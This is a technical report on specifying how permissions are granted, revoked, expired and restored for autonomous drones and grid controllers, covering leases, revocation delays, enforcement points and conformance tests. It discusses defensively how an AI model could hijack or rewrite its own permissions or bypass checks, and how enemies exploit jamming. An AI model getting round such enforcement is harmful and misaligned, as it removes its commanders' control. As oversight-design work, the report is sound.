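| NIST | Guidelines on issuing and revoking software agents' permissions | Some federal agencies, but not national security systems |
| NERC and FERC | A binding rule for controllers on the grid | Utilities and others that run the North American grid |
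| US Department of Defense | A military standard | Contractors whose contracts require it |

A common specification is difficult to establish because each standards body serves the people who already use its standards. A utility, for example, has no reason to ask NATO for a standard. Proposing one isn't especially hard. Anyone may propose a new standard to NERC, although utilities then have a large say in what happens to it.

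A common specification could also emerge under the new mandate in Geneva. The United States has suggested subgroups for specific legal or technical questions, according to the United Nations transcript. A subgroup could draft a technical annex like the one on mines, but any of the 128 states could block it.

### What the new American command changes

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could give the United States a large buyer that can insist on compatible equipment, something like the EU's position on railways. It is supposed to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has to organise and buy for itself. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. The office preparing for the new command already oversees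 the development and purchase of uncrewed systems across the department. If it refused to buy any drone that could not provide its permissions in a common format, manufacturers would soon agree on one.

Nothing public suggests that the command plans to write a common specification. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, describes its approved mission as working with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly. The mission as quoted does not mention standards or permissions. The deadlines concern a commander, career fields for robotics specialists and talks with Congress about the command's powers.

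Its buying plans could work against a common format. The preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, is meant to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Ukraine's experience suggests this is a good way to get drones that soldiers want. But it also means more people buying more kinds of drone, each with its own rules for what to do when the link comes back, unless somebody sets a common requirement first. The memo gives the command's planners until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's proposed acquisition powers, which could include the power to set that requirement.

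## How fast can authority be withdrawn, and when may it return?

Any common requirement for drones would have to state how long a drone may keep acting after its captain cancels an order. Allowing no time at all is a problem when the link is down. If the captain cancels at 14:35, four minutes after the link dropped, the drone receives nothing, just as it would if he had not cancelled, so its software has to behave the same way in both cases. A drone that keeps its permission during the silence may act after a cancellation, while one that gives it up will sometimes stop when the captain wanted it to carry on.

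Asking the captain before every action doesn't solve this either, because his approval takes time to reach the drone and he may change his mind in the meantime. Revocation over a radio link can't be immediate, but a specification can set a maximum delay.

### Leases

The usual way to set that limit is a lease, which expires unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for file servers. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program from a server with a ten-second lease. For ten seconds it can use its own copy without checking with the server, and after that it has to check again. Before installing a new version of the program, the server waits for every workstation with a lease to agree, but if one doesn't answer, the server waits only until that workstation's lease runs out.

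So the server can safely proceed without hearing from the missing workstation. Similarly, a captain who has lost contact with his drone could stop renewing its lease, wait until the lease must have ended, and then send his troops into the box on the map. ETCS uses timers on sections of track for much the same purpose.

The captain's condition that an operator be on the link is already a kind of lease, whose length nobody has stated. The drone detects a broken link only when expected messages stop arriving, so a programmer has to choose how many seconds of silence count as a break.

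Leases depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's version of the lease to allow for this:

holder's term = max(0, server's term − delivery time − ε)

Here ε is an allowance for clock error. With half a second for delivery and an allowance of one second, a 60-second lease gives the drone 58.5 usable seconds. A slow drone clock is dangerous because the drone may keep acting on a lease that the captain believes has ended. If the clock runs fast, the drone stops early, which is a nuisance but does not exceed the captain's limit.

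The captain's station can send the lease as a duration, so the two clocks don't have to show the same time of day. This helps when an enemy is falsifying satellite time. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million drifts by only three thousandths of a second in a minute. The drone should count from the moment it asks for a renewal. If it counted from the moment the reply arrived, an enemy could lengthen the lease by delaying the reply.

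### The longest possible delay

A cancelled permission ends when the cancellation arrives or the lease runs out, whichever happens first. The enforcement point then needs a moment to block the action. Let D be the time the cancellation takes to arrive, R the time left on the lease when the captain cancels, ε the clock error, and E the time the enforcement point needs.

longest further action = min(D, R + ε) + E

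Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds and the captain's station renews it every 20 seconds. The clocks may differ by one second, the drone makes no allowance for this, and blocking an action takes 0.2 seconds. These figures are invented.

| What happens | Cancellation arrives after | Lease left | Longest further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works | 0.5 s | At least 40 s | 0.7 s |
| The link fails just after a renewal, and the captain cancels 5 s later | Never | 55 s | 56.2 s |
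| The same, but the link recovers in time to deliver the message | 12 s | 55 s | 12.2 s |
| The link fails just before a renewal is due, and the captain cancels 5 s later | Never | 35 s | 36.2 s |
| The captain cancels 70 s after the last renewal | Never | None | None |

The last row shows the captain's actual position at 14:35. Under a 60-second lease, the drone would have lost its permission about three minutes before he cancelled.

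The limit holds only if his station stops renewing the lease, even in the background, the moment he cancels, and the enforcement point checks the lease before every action.

### What short leases cost

If 56 seconds is too long, the obvious remedy is a shorter lease. Short leases add little load to file servers. In Gray and Cheriton's model, fitted to measurements from one workstation, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level when workstations checked every time. The server's total load was within 5% of the load with leases that never expired. But the model is based on the assumption that failures are too rare to affect average performance. A workstation can normally renew a lapsed lease by sending another request, which a jammed drone can't do.

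Suppose outages last 30 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The chance that an outage outlasts a lease with R seconds left is e^(−R/30). When the link fails, a 60-second lease has between 40 and 60 seconds left, depending on when it was last renewed. So between 14% and 26% of outages will end the drone's permission even though nobody cancelled it.

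| Lease | Renewed every | Longest action after a cancellation | Outages that end the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 4 s | 13.2 s | 67–77% |
| 60 s | 20 s | 61.2 s | 14–26% |
| 300 s | 100 s | 301.2 s | About 0.1% at most |

With the 60-second lease, the drone would have an average chance of about 19% of losing its permission in a single outage, if links fail at random moments. Over ten independent outages, the chance of losing it at least once would be 88%. Renewing every five seconds would lower the range for a single outage to 14–16%, but would give an enemy four times as many transmissions to detect. The calculation also overstates the benefit of longer leases, because a jammer can choose to stay on for six minutes.

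Given these numbers, different permissions probably need different leases. Permission to engage might last 12 seconds, while permission to fly home might last until the battery runs out. A breaker controller might need a long lease for isolating a fault and a short one for switching the line back on.

Renewing many leases separately would take many messages. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues group files so that the holder needs both a short lease on the whole group and a longer lease on each file. In simulations using records of web traffic, this reduced messages at servers by 40%. A drone could similarly hold one short lease on its connection to the captain and longer leases on particular permissions.

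### When leases add up

A chain of leases can take much longer to end than any single lease. Suppose headquarters gives the captain's station a 60-second lease, the station gives one to the patrol drone, and the patrol drone gives one to the second drone. Headquarters cancels everything just after renewing the station's lease, but its message doesn't get through, while the local links still work.

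- Just before 60 seconds, the station's lease is about to end, and it renews the patrol drone's.
- Just before 120 seconds, the patrol drone renews the second drone's.
- At about 180 seconds, the second drone's lease ends.

Every machine in the chain obeyed a 60-second limit, yet the last one kept its permission for three minutes. The end-time part of the narrowing rule prevents this because no child lease may outlast its parent. All three leases then end within 60 seconds, plus clock error and enforcement time. However, an outage on any of the three links can now stop the second drone. The second drone may also receive a very short lease, since a patrol drone with eight seconds left on its own lease can pass on at most eight.

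### Counting actions instead of seconds

A fast machine can do a lot of damage in 60 seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of actions as well as, or instead of, the time. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity software. His model treats a permission that an agent carries as a cached copy, like the copies of data that processors keep nearby. When the original changes, the copy is out of date until something updates or discards it.

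He compares four ways of dealing with outdated permissions by simulating each in three invented business settings. Time passes in ticks, which could stand for milliseconds or minutes. Each figure is the number of actions that agents took after losing their authority, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | His limit on unauthorised actions | Sales agent | Payment agents | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
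| The authority tells every holder at once | Speed × message delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Agents check at intervals | Speed × (message delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Leases | Speed × lease length | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| A budget of actions, then a new check | The size of the budget | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent performs 100 actions per tick and loses its authority at the start. It can still take 6,000 actions under a 60-tick lease, but only 50 under a budget of 50 actions. Parakhin calls this 120-fold reduction his central result. The arithmetic is sound, but the simulation adds little because nothing in this setting is random and all ten runs gave the same answer. One of the matches he reports as exact also needs correcting. For agents that check at intervals, he gets 2,400 actions by using a message delay of one tick, but his stated delay for this setting is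 five ticks, which would give 2,800.

The other settings are less favourable to budgets. In the payments setting, ten agents in a three-level chain act about once every two ticks, and budgets did slightly worse than leases. The timing helped the leases, which lasted 120 ticks and had only 20 left when the cancellation came at tick 100. In the third setting, software detects an agent that has started to misbehave and revokes its permission automatically. Parakhin reports that budgets did 184 times better than leases, but he had set the leases to 3,000 ticks in a simulation that lasted 300, so none of them could expire. Checking at intervals did better than budgets here.

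Budgets also add overhead. If a check takes one tick, Parakhin estimates the overhead at 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of ten. He acknowledges that a budget limits how many actions a hijacked agent can take but not how harmful they are. The agent could use all 50 on the most harmful actions it is allowed to take.

This matters more for weapons, where even one shot may be too many. A budget also doesn't expire with time. If the captain cancels at 14:35 and the message never arrives, a drone with a budget of one shot and no lease could still fire at 15:50. Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten actions a second should not hold permissions limited by time. Giving them both limits would be safer. A drone with a lease and a budget can fire only its remaining shots, and only until the lease expires.

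### Actions already under way

The calculation so far covers when the drone must stop starting new actions, but some that it started earlier may still be under way. Suppose that at 14:29 it sent an artillery battery a request for a shell, and the battery queued it. The captain then cancels and the drone confirms, but the shell still lands.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, study this problem in software, where an agent's unfinished work may sit in queues, scheduled jobs and other companies' systems. They treat a cancellation as a request and its acknowledgement as proof only that somebody received it. Their remedy first stops anyone issuing new permissions under the cancelled authority, then puts a barrier, which they call a fence, at each place where an action takes effect. In their small test suite, which used no outside services, an already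 scheduled action went through in three runs without the fence. The fence blocked it in four other runs, including one after a restart.

In the example, the artillery battery needs its own fence. It would check the captain's authority just before firing, instead of relying on the check it made when the request arrived.

Zhu and Wang also allow three answers to the question of whether everything has stopped: yes, no and indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, and a timeout alone never changes that to yes. So once the lease has ended, the captain can be confident that the drone will not be allowed to begin another attack, provided its clock and enforcement point work, but he still needs evidence from the battery before he sends anyone into the box.

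A shell in flight cannot be recalled, and neither can many guided weapons. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, describes missiles that switch on a seeker some distance after launch, find a radar and destroy it. No human supervises or controls the missile on the way, so nobody can stop it if the radar turns out to be on a hospital roof.

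For such a weapon, the calculation must include the time to impact. If the patrol drone's missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target, the last hit could come 40.7 seconds after a cancellation sent over a working link, and 96.2 seconds after one that never reaches the drone. The drone could be programmed not to fire with less than 40 seconds left on its lease, so that the missile lands before the lease expires. This would not help a captain who changes his mind while the missile is in flight.

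A specification therefore needs to identify the *commit point*, the last moment at which the machine can still abandon an action. For an unguided shell, this is when the gun fires. For a loitering munition that can break off its attack, it may be a few seconds before impact. The permission check should happen as close to that point as possible. The strictest version is a lease of zero length, under which the machine must get new permission before each shot and doesn't fire without it.

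A simpler rule is to require every action to be reversible. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual preprint that reports no measurements, adopts this rule for autonomous software in large companies. The rule might suit a change to a price list, but it would rule out firing a weapon. It partly suits opening a circuit breaker, which can be closed again, although closing it doesn't undo what happened during the power cut.

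Some weapons give operators no way to cancel an attack after takeoff. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays a New York Times report about a July attack in which experts believe Russia killed people without a human in the loop for the first time. *Blitzkrieg*, a personal blog by elmerdata that draws on the same reporting, states that the drone carried no radio antennas. If so, D in the formula was infinite, and the only revocation that could have worked, apart from shooting the drone down, was a built-in time limit.

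### Getting permission back

In the worked example, the drone's permission ends about a minute after the link drops. The link returns at 14:41, and the drone's designers have to decide what that changes.

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli sets out a rule of cutting permission at once and restoring it slowly. This would prevent rapid switching around a limit, which he calls permission flapping. Engineers deal with similar problems through *hysteresis*, using different conditions for switching on and off. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 doesn't keep switching when the temperature hovers around 19.

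Suppose the drone may engage only while its estimated position error is at most 10 metres. The table shows twelve readings, taken one second apart, and the results of applying three possible rules to them.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in metres | 8 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Block above 10, otherwise allow | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
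| Block above 10, restore below 6 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block above 10, restore after five readings in a row below 6 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The permission changes six times in twelve seconds with a single limit, but only twice with either of the other rules. The last rule also guards against a brief false improvement, such as one very good reading among the bad ones. Oktenli similarly says that one clean frame should not erase thirty seconds of corrupted evidence.

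Waiting has a price as well. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres during five readings. Oktenli wants the recovery rule to differ between, say, a short-range defence against a mass attack and a loitering munition near civilians. He asks each programme to do four things:

- List what must be true for each kind of action, so that lawyers and commanders can review the list before anyone uses the weapon.
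- Make permissions end at once when a mandatory condition fails, and return only on stronger evidence.
- Tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it.
- Have testers attack the recovery rule as well as the sensors.

The third item covers the truck at 14:41. If the captain's permission applied to the truck the drone was tracking as number 17, and the drone lost that track during the outage, the truck it finds afterwards is number 18. The permission doesn't carry over, even if it is the same truck. For the fourth item, a tester could jam the drone for nine seconds out of every ten and plot its permissions to see whether it is allowed to fire during any of the one-second gaps.

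The article contains no figures or trials, so its case rests on its reasoning and on the long use of hysteresis elsewhere. The reasoning is good for measurements such as position error, except when an enemy can fake them. An enemy who can make the error look small for one second can perhaps do so for five, so a persistently small error also needs confirmation from a second, independent source.

Persistence is much weaker evidence about the captain's intentions, because a steady link shows only that his station is working. Oktenli treats fresh operator input as one option among several, but it should be compulsory when permission was lost because contact with the principal was lost.

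*SemDHT* (2026), a design for finding services in networks of software agents, has lease rules that would suit this case. A committee can renew a lease only while the old one is still running, and only up to a maximum length from the time of approval. If the lease has lapsed, its holder has to go through full certification again. Revocations stay on record permanently, even after the old lease would have ended. Under similar rules, the drone at 14:41 would collect any cancellations it had missed, find the captain's from 14:35, and remain blocked. If he had not cancelled, it would still have to ask him for a new grant, and he could look at the current video before deciding.

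### The jamming objection

Oktenli himself raises the objection that if a weapon loses permission when its link or navigation fails, the enemy has a reason to jam it. For example, the enemy could use a jammer to protect trucks parked in a valley.

He replies that the enemy is already attacking communications and navigation, and that letting the weapon keep full permission doesn't defeat the attack but only lets the weapon fire with worse information. He would have designers set a "degraded-mode floor" before the mission, which is the set of permissions that a weapon keeps when conditions are bad. Besides flying and tracking, these might even include engaging certain targets if several independent onboard sensors agree about them.

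Choosing the floor in advance matters more as the software becomes less predictable. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), a test pilot's account of working with uncrewed combat aircraft, explains that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact with the pilot. Newer software may not follow a script. A floor would let such an aircraft choose an unexpected route home but not a target.

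Oktenli's reply works well against the claim that jamming justifies full permission, but it doesn't remove the sanctuary. A truck that only a connected drone may attack is safe while the drone is jammed, and the floor only lets the drone do other useful work in the meantime.

Slow recovery can also let an enemy maintain the sanctuary with less jamming, which the article does not discuss. Under the five-reading rule in the table, an enemy who spoils one reading in every five can keep the weapon blocked indefinitely while jamming only a fifth of the time. Under the single limit, the same jamming would block it for one second in five. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and argues for slow recovery because otherwise the enemy could choose when the weapon regains permission. He is right about that, but slow recovery also lets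 an enemy use the same intermittent interference to keep the weapon blocked. Designers could reduce this effect by requiring, say, 12 good readings out of 15, though a weapon could then regain permission despite recent bad readings.

Armed forces under pressure are moving towards giving autonomous systems more authority. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, and that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. A commander whose troops are under fire may reasonably prefer a drone that can still shoot when jammed to one that only circles and relays data.

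He can have one without giving up control of permissions. Before take-off, he could grant a second, narrower permission for use without a link, allowing one shot at an armoured vehicle inside a smaller box during the next ten minutes. This would be riskier than requiring a link, and he could not cancel it once the jamming started. But he would have chosen the targets, the place and the end time himself, and the drone's record would show that.

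## What would count as an authority-lifecycle specification?

A captain who grants a drone a second, narrower permission for when it has no communications link must write it in a form that every manufacturer's drones will apply the same way. A specification that made this possible would need five things: binding wording, a defined authority record, defined states and transitions, declared time limits, and conformance tests. These criteria are this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them.

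| Missing element | What the document is instead | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Binding wording | Guidance | A builder can ignore any part of it and still claim to follow it |
| Authority record | A control protocol | The drone knows which station to obey, but not what the captain allowed |
| States and transitions | A data format | Two drones read the same order and behave differently when the link returns |
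| Declared time limits | An interface description | A drone that stops an hour after a cancellation still complies |
| Conformance tests | A proposal | Each builder tests its own reading of the text |

The specification should include tests because writing them reveals where careful readers disagree about the text. This is the easiest item to dispute, since a text can be precise enough to test before anyone has written a test for it, and many good standards got their test suites later. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, supports including them. He blamed much of the insecurity of computers at the time on the lack of a formal model, which would have turned security needs into technical requirements and given buyers criteria for accepting a product. He also thought an earlier official report might have done harm by listing criteria that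 were necessary but not sufficient.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) meets all five parts of the threshold for trains, so the threshold is not too strict to meet. It also doesn't require particular numbers. A programme may choose a lease of 12 seconds or 300, as long as it declares which.

### Eleven properties

A document could pass the threshold and still cover only part of the lifecycle, or cover it badly. These properties are a way to judge how much it covers.

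| Property | Reason | Testable sentence | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named principal and traceable chain | Somebody has to answer for each action | Every grant must identify a person or office, and its parent grant if it has one | Nobody can establish who let the second drone follow the truck |
| Scope by action, place and time | Builders interpret loose orders differently | Every grant must list actions from a published vocabulary, an area, and start and end times | The drone follows the truck over the ridge |
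| Narrowing when passed on | Nobody can give away more than they have | An enforcement point must reject a grant that exceeds what its parent has left | Two drones each fire the captain's one shot |
| Expiry | It works without a message | An enforcement point must block new actions after the grant's end time | Permission to fire outlives the mission |
| Revocation | A cancellation may miss some delegates | Within the declared time, no enforcement point may accept the cancelled grant or any grant that depends on it | Troops enter the box while another drone can still fire |
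| Lost-contact behaviour | Silence has several possible causes | Every grant must state which actions may continue without contact, and for how long | A programmer's old default decides what happens at 14:31 |
| Conditions for restoration | Conditions can look good for a moment | After an outage, permission to engage must stay blocked until the principal issues a new grant | The drone fires at 14:41 on a cancelled order |
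| Precedence | Two principals can disagree | Given the same conflicting grants, every enforcement point must reach the same result | One drone obeys the captain and its twin obeys the colonel |
| Enforcement outside the governed software | An enemy may control that software | The enforcement point must block forbidden actions even if the planning software requests all of them | A hijacked AI model approves its own attack |
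| Tamper-evident record | The people involved may want to change it | An auditor must be able to match each action to a grant and detect altered or missing entries | An inquiry has only the unit's word for what happened |
| Test method | Laboratories can measure differently | Each requirement must have a procedure and a pass limit | A drone passes in one country and fails in another |

Precedence rules have to cover companies as well as rival officers. The June presidential memorandum bans companies from disabling military AI, and a specification could express that ban by leaving the manufacturer off the list of those who may revoke a grant of authority. But if the manufacturer discovered a dangerous fault, someone on the list would have to act on its warning.

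### What the enforcement point has to be like

In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and worried that a hostile user could program their way past its controls. Anderson recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

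- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

On the patrol drone, the first requirement means that the AI cannot rewrite its own permissions. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) covers changes made by hand as well as by program, so the requirement also covers changes a technician makes with a laptop.

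The second requirement is that the check apply to every route to the weapon, including the maintenance port and any emergency override. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements itself. A crew could still have an override switch, but its software would need the same protection and testing as the enforcement point.

One Honeywell operating system of the period failed on size. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse fully. Dantuluri and Sundi built an enforcement point in about 160 lines, which shows that a basic one can be much smaller.

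But a small enforcement point can't check everything in the captain's order. It can compare a position with a box on a map using little code, but recognising a truck takes a large trained model that nobody can test completely. The enforcement point therefore has to accept another component's report that the vehicle matches. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on a report of this kind. A specification can at least require the drone to record which component reported the match, and the captain can keep the box small and the time short in case the report is wrong.

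The reference monitor also rests on assumptions that are doubtful in a war. Anderson assumed that other measures would identify users, protect communications and guard the equipment, and that the hardware would work. An enemy may attack all of these on a drone.

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) look for ways round a check by asking which combinations of separately controlled parties could cause an action by any route, including software updates, recovery procedures and overrides. In a protocol from their own company, the normal route needed five parties, but replacing a certificate opened a route that needed only three. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it leaves open whether anyone could bypass the check in the deployed product. The method is still useful for reviewing a drone. If the manufacturer alone can replace the software in both the AI and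 the enforcement point, the two are not separate, even if they run on different computers.

### The captain's order as a record

This record rewrites the 14:00 order, with invented details.

```
GRANT          B-0417
Parent         BN-0032, battalion commander
Principal      Commander, B Company
Holder         Patrol drone 3
May pass on    TRACK only, to one drone, no further
Conflicts      A block beats a permission for the same action;
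               only its issuer or a superior can lift it

ACTION         SEARCH, TRACK
Where          Valley, area V2
When           14:00 to 16:00
No contact     Continue until 16:00
After outage   Check for missed cancellations, then continue

ACTION         ENGAGE
Target         Vehicle description 12
Where          Box 3
When           14:00 to 16:00
Conditions     Position error 10 m or less;
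               operator responded within the last 60 s
Budget         1 shot
Lease          12 s, renewed every 4 s
No contact     Block when the lease ends
After outage   New grant from the principal
Revocation     No new shot more than 13.2 s after cancellation

ACTION         RETURN
Where          Corridor R1 to base
When           14:00 until landing
No contact     Continue
After outage   No approval needed

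SIGNATURE      B Company command key
```

The 13.2 seconds are the limit calculated earlier for a 12-second lease. The principal is an office, so the captain's successor can cancel the grant if the captain is wounded.

Filling in the form makes the captain decide things that the original order left to a programmer. The drone may keep tracking without a link, so it might continue until 16:00 even if a cancellation is sent during an outage. The captain can see this before take-off and shorten the period if it is too long.

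Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires an interface that clearly indicates which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. A record like this would give the interface something definite to display.

### One conformance test

The test below covers permission to engage after an outage. The tester replaces the weapon with a recorder on its release line, and the planning software with a program that sends ten firing requests a second. Simulated inputs keep the other conditions true. The test copy of the grant allows 10,000 shots, so that the shot limit doesn't end the test early. A separate test covers the one-shot limit.

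1. With the link working, confirm that the recorder registers shots.
2. Cut the link just after a lease renewal. Five seconds later, cancel the grant at the captain's station.
3. Confirm that no shot occurs more than 13.2 seconds after the link was cut.
4. After ten minutes, restore the link but hold back the cancellation. Replay copies of the old grant and its last renewal. Confirm that no shot occurs.
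5. Deliver the cancellation, and confirm that the drone acknowledges it and still doesn't fire.
6. Issue a new grant. Confirm that shots resume within two seconds.
7. Compare the drone's record with the recorder. Then alter one entry in a copy, and confirm that the auditor's software detects the change.

The tester repeats this 1,000 times, cutting the link at different points between renewals. One shot outside the limits is a failure.

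Steps 1 and 6 are there because a drone with a broken trigger would pass steps 3 to 5. The recorder sits on the release line because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a refusal at one checkpoint doesn't rule out the action happening by another route.

If the runs are independent, 1,000 without a failure would give 95% confidence that the drone fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000 under these conditions. They would show much less about a clever enemy, who would look for conditions that the test left out. Anderson was similarly sceptical of testing a computer by having a team try to break in, because a team that doesn't succeed shows only that it didn't find a way. His requirement for a small, analysable mechanism therefore still matters after a good test result.

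Attacks still belong in the test suite, and Dantuluri and Sundi provide a starting list. They tried removing a restriction from a token, widening one, presenting a token that depended on a cancelled one, and sending a restriction the software couldn't read. Their enforcement point blocked all four. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the machine it belonged to. So a drone test should include an attacker who has extracted the keys from a captured drone.

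The test treats the AI as a black box, an approach that Oktenli also recommends in his June article for the Modern War Institute.

### A public format with secret values

Armed forces could publish the field names, the action vocabulary, the transition rules and the test procedures while keeping the 12 seconds, the vehicle description and the coordinates secret. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that a protection mechanism should depend only on keeping things like keys and passwords secret, not on keeping its design secret.

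A laboratory could run the public tests with dummy values and publish the results. A second laboratory, with cleared staff, could repeat them with the real values and publish only whether the drone passed. An ally who borrowed the drone would receive the real values encrypted and could load them without special software.

A programme could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret record, using a one-way function like the one in macaroons. If an inquiry later obtained the record, it could check that nobody had changed it. The programme would need to mix a long random number into the fingerprint. Otherwise an enemy who could guess the rest of the record could try every lease length from 1 to 300 seconds until one produced the published fingerprint.

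Outsiders still could not judge whether the values were sensible. A drone with a 24-hour lease on permission to engage could pass every test, as long as it stopped after 24 hours. They also could not tell whether vehicle description 12 also matches an ambulance, or whether the drones in the field use the values that the laboratory tested. Publishing a ceiling, such as "no lease to engage exceeds 60 seconds", would address the first problem, but an enemy would then know how long to jam. This may matter less than it seems, since an enemy might learn the number anyway by capturing a drone or jamming enough of them.

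### How seven existing documents score

The scores below are judgments. "Full" means that a document requires or defines the property for its own kind of machine, and "partial" means that it covers only part of the property or leaves it optional.

| Property | JAUS | STANAG 4586 | ETCS | UN Regulation 157 | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | OAuth | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and chain | None | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
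| Scope | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Narrowing when passed on | None | Partial | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| Expiry | Partial | None | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Revocation | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Lost contact | Partial | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | None | Partial |
| Restoration | Partial | None | Full | Full | None | Partial | None |
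| Precedence | Full | Partial | Full | Partial | None | None | None |
| Outside enforcement | None | None | Full | None | None | Partial | None |
| Record | None | None | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Test method | Partial | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |

ETCS does best, with seven full scores. It gets only partial credit for revocation because an emergency stop has to reach the train to work, and by default there is no limit on how long a train can go without radio contact. Its "none" for narrowing is a little unfair, since a train has nobody to pass its authority to, but a programme that copied ETCS for drones would have to add narrowing.

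For the car regulation, the driver counts as the principal and an unresponsive driver counts as lost contact. Revocation gets full credit because the driver can take the wheel, though partial credit would also be reasonable because the car may ignore her input if it predicts a collision.

JAUS gets full credit for precedence because its numerical codes determine which station has control, though not what happens to the previous controller's standing orders. STANAG 4586's scores are the least certain because its autonomy messages may express more than their names suggest. TS 8200 gets partial credit where it discusses a subject, because it is a framework and sets no limits to measure against. The directive's partial score for lost contact is generous because it covers the case only by implication.

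OAuth partly covers nine of the eleven properties and fully covers none. Dantuluri and Sundi give it a higher score, but token exchange also allows impersonation, and they acknowledge that none of the standards they compare requires decisions to be made outside the AI model. They identify the missing piece as a *profile*, a document that makes a general standard's optional parts compulsory for one use. No existing profile produces, at each handover, a token that is narrower, tied to its new holder, short-lived and checked outside the model.

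Even combined, the seven documents would not make a complete specification, because none gets full credit for the chain of principals, for narrowing or for the record.

### Properties that conflict

Fast revocation conflicts with useful work during an outage, as the arithmetic of leases showed. Some of the other conflicts are less obvious.

A traceable chain helps an investigator, but an enemy who captures the drone can also use it to learn which units are nearby. The drone could carry code numbers instead of names, with headquarters holding the list that matches numbers to names. An ally would then need access to part of that list before trusting the grant.

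Letting a block override a permission is a cautious rule for weapons, but it would let an enemy who stole one officer's key ground every drone under that officer. A specification could limit each key to the units its owner commands and require a second key to block a whole fleet, though this would slow the response to a real danger.

Protecting the check from tampering conflicts with keeping it repairable. Keys expire and software has bugs, so somebody must be able to replace both, but any means of doing so could also be used to bypass the check. Requiring two separately controlled organisations to approve a change reduces this risk, but a unit at the front may be unable to contact either.

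Keeping the record is also a problem, because a drone is easier to detect if it sends its log home continuously and may lose the log in a crash if it stores it on board. It could send a short fingerprint of the log whenever it had a link. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering with a recovered log, but it could not restore a log destroyed in a crash.

### One standard, or a core with profiles?

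A single standard for weapons and power grids would be easy to cite in contracts, and one laboratory could test both kinds of system. But it would have to include rules that make sense for only one of them. For example, refusing to act when in doubt suits a weapon better than a circuit breaker.

A common core with a profile for each sector would be better than two unrelated standards, which would duplicate a lot of work. Both sectors need to identify principals, compare scopes, calculate how long a cancelled permission can stay in effect and protect a record. Standards for safety-related electronics are already organised in a similar way. IEC 61508 sets general requirements, and process plants and machinery have their own standards based on it.

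| Subject | Common core | Weapon profile | Grid profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | How to define an action and compare two scopes | Search, track, engage | Open or close a named breaker |
| Place | Every grant has a boundary | Areas on a map | Equipment on a network diagram |
| Lost contact | Every action has a declared behaviour | Block engagement unless the grant allows it | Keep isolating faults, but block other switching |
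| Restoration | Every blocked action has a declared way back | A new grant from the principal | A few automatic attempts, then an engineer |
| Conflicts | A block beats a permission for the same action | Rank within the chain of command | A repair crew's safety tag stops everyone from closing that breaker |
| Secrecy | Which fields a programme may keep secret | Most values | Few values |

The core should let a principal block a named action. It should not contain a general "halt" command, because the word means different things in the two sectors. With a breaker, for example, an engineer will often want to block either opening or closing while leaving the other available.

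The main risk is that the core becomes as general as TS 8200 and no system can fail it. One safeguard would be to keep a sentence in the core only if a laboratory could use it to fail both a drone and a breaker controller. The sentence on narrowing meets this test because a tester can offer either machine a grant that exceeds its parent grant. A sentence about targets couldn't be used to fail a breaker controller, so it belongs in the weapon profile.

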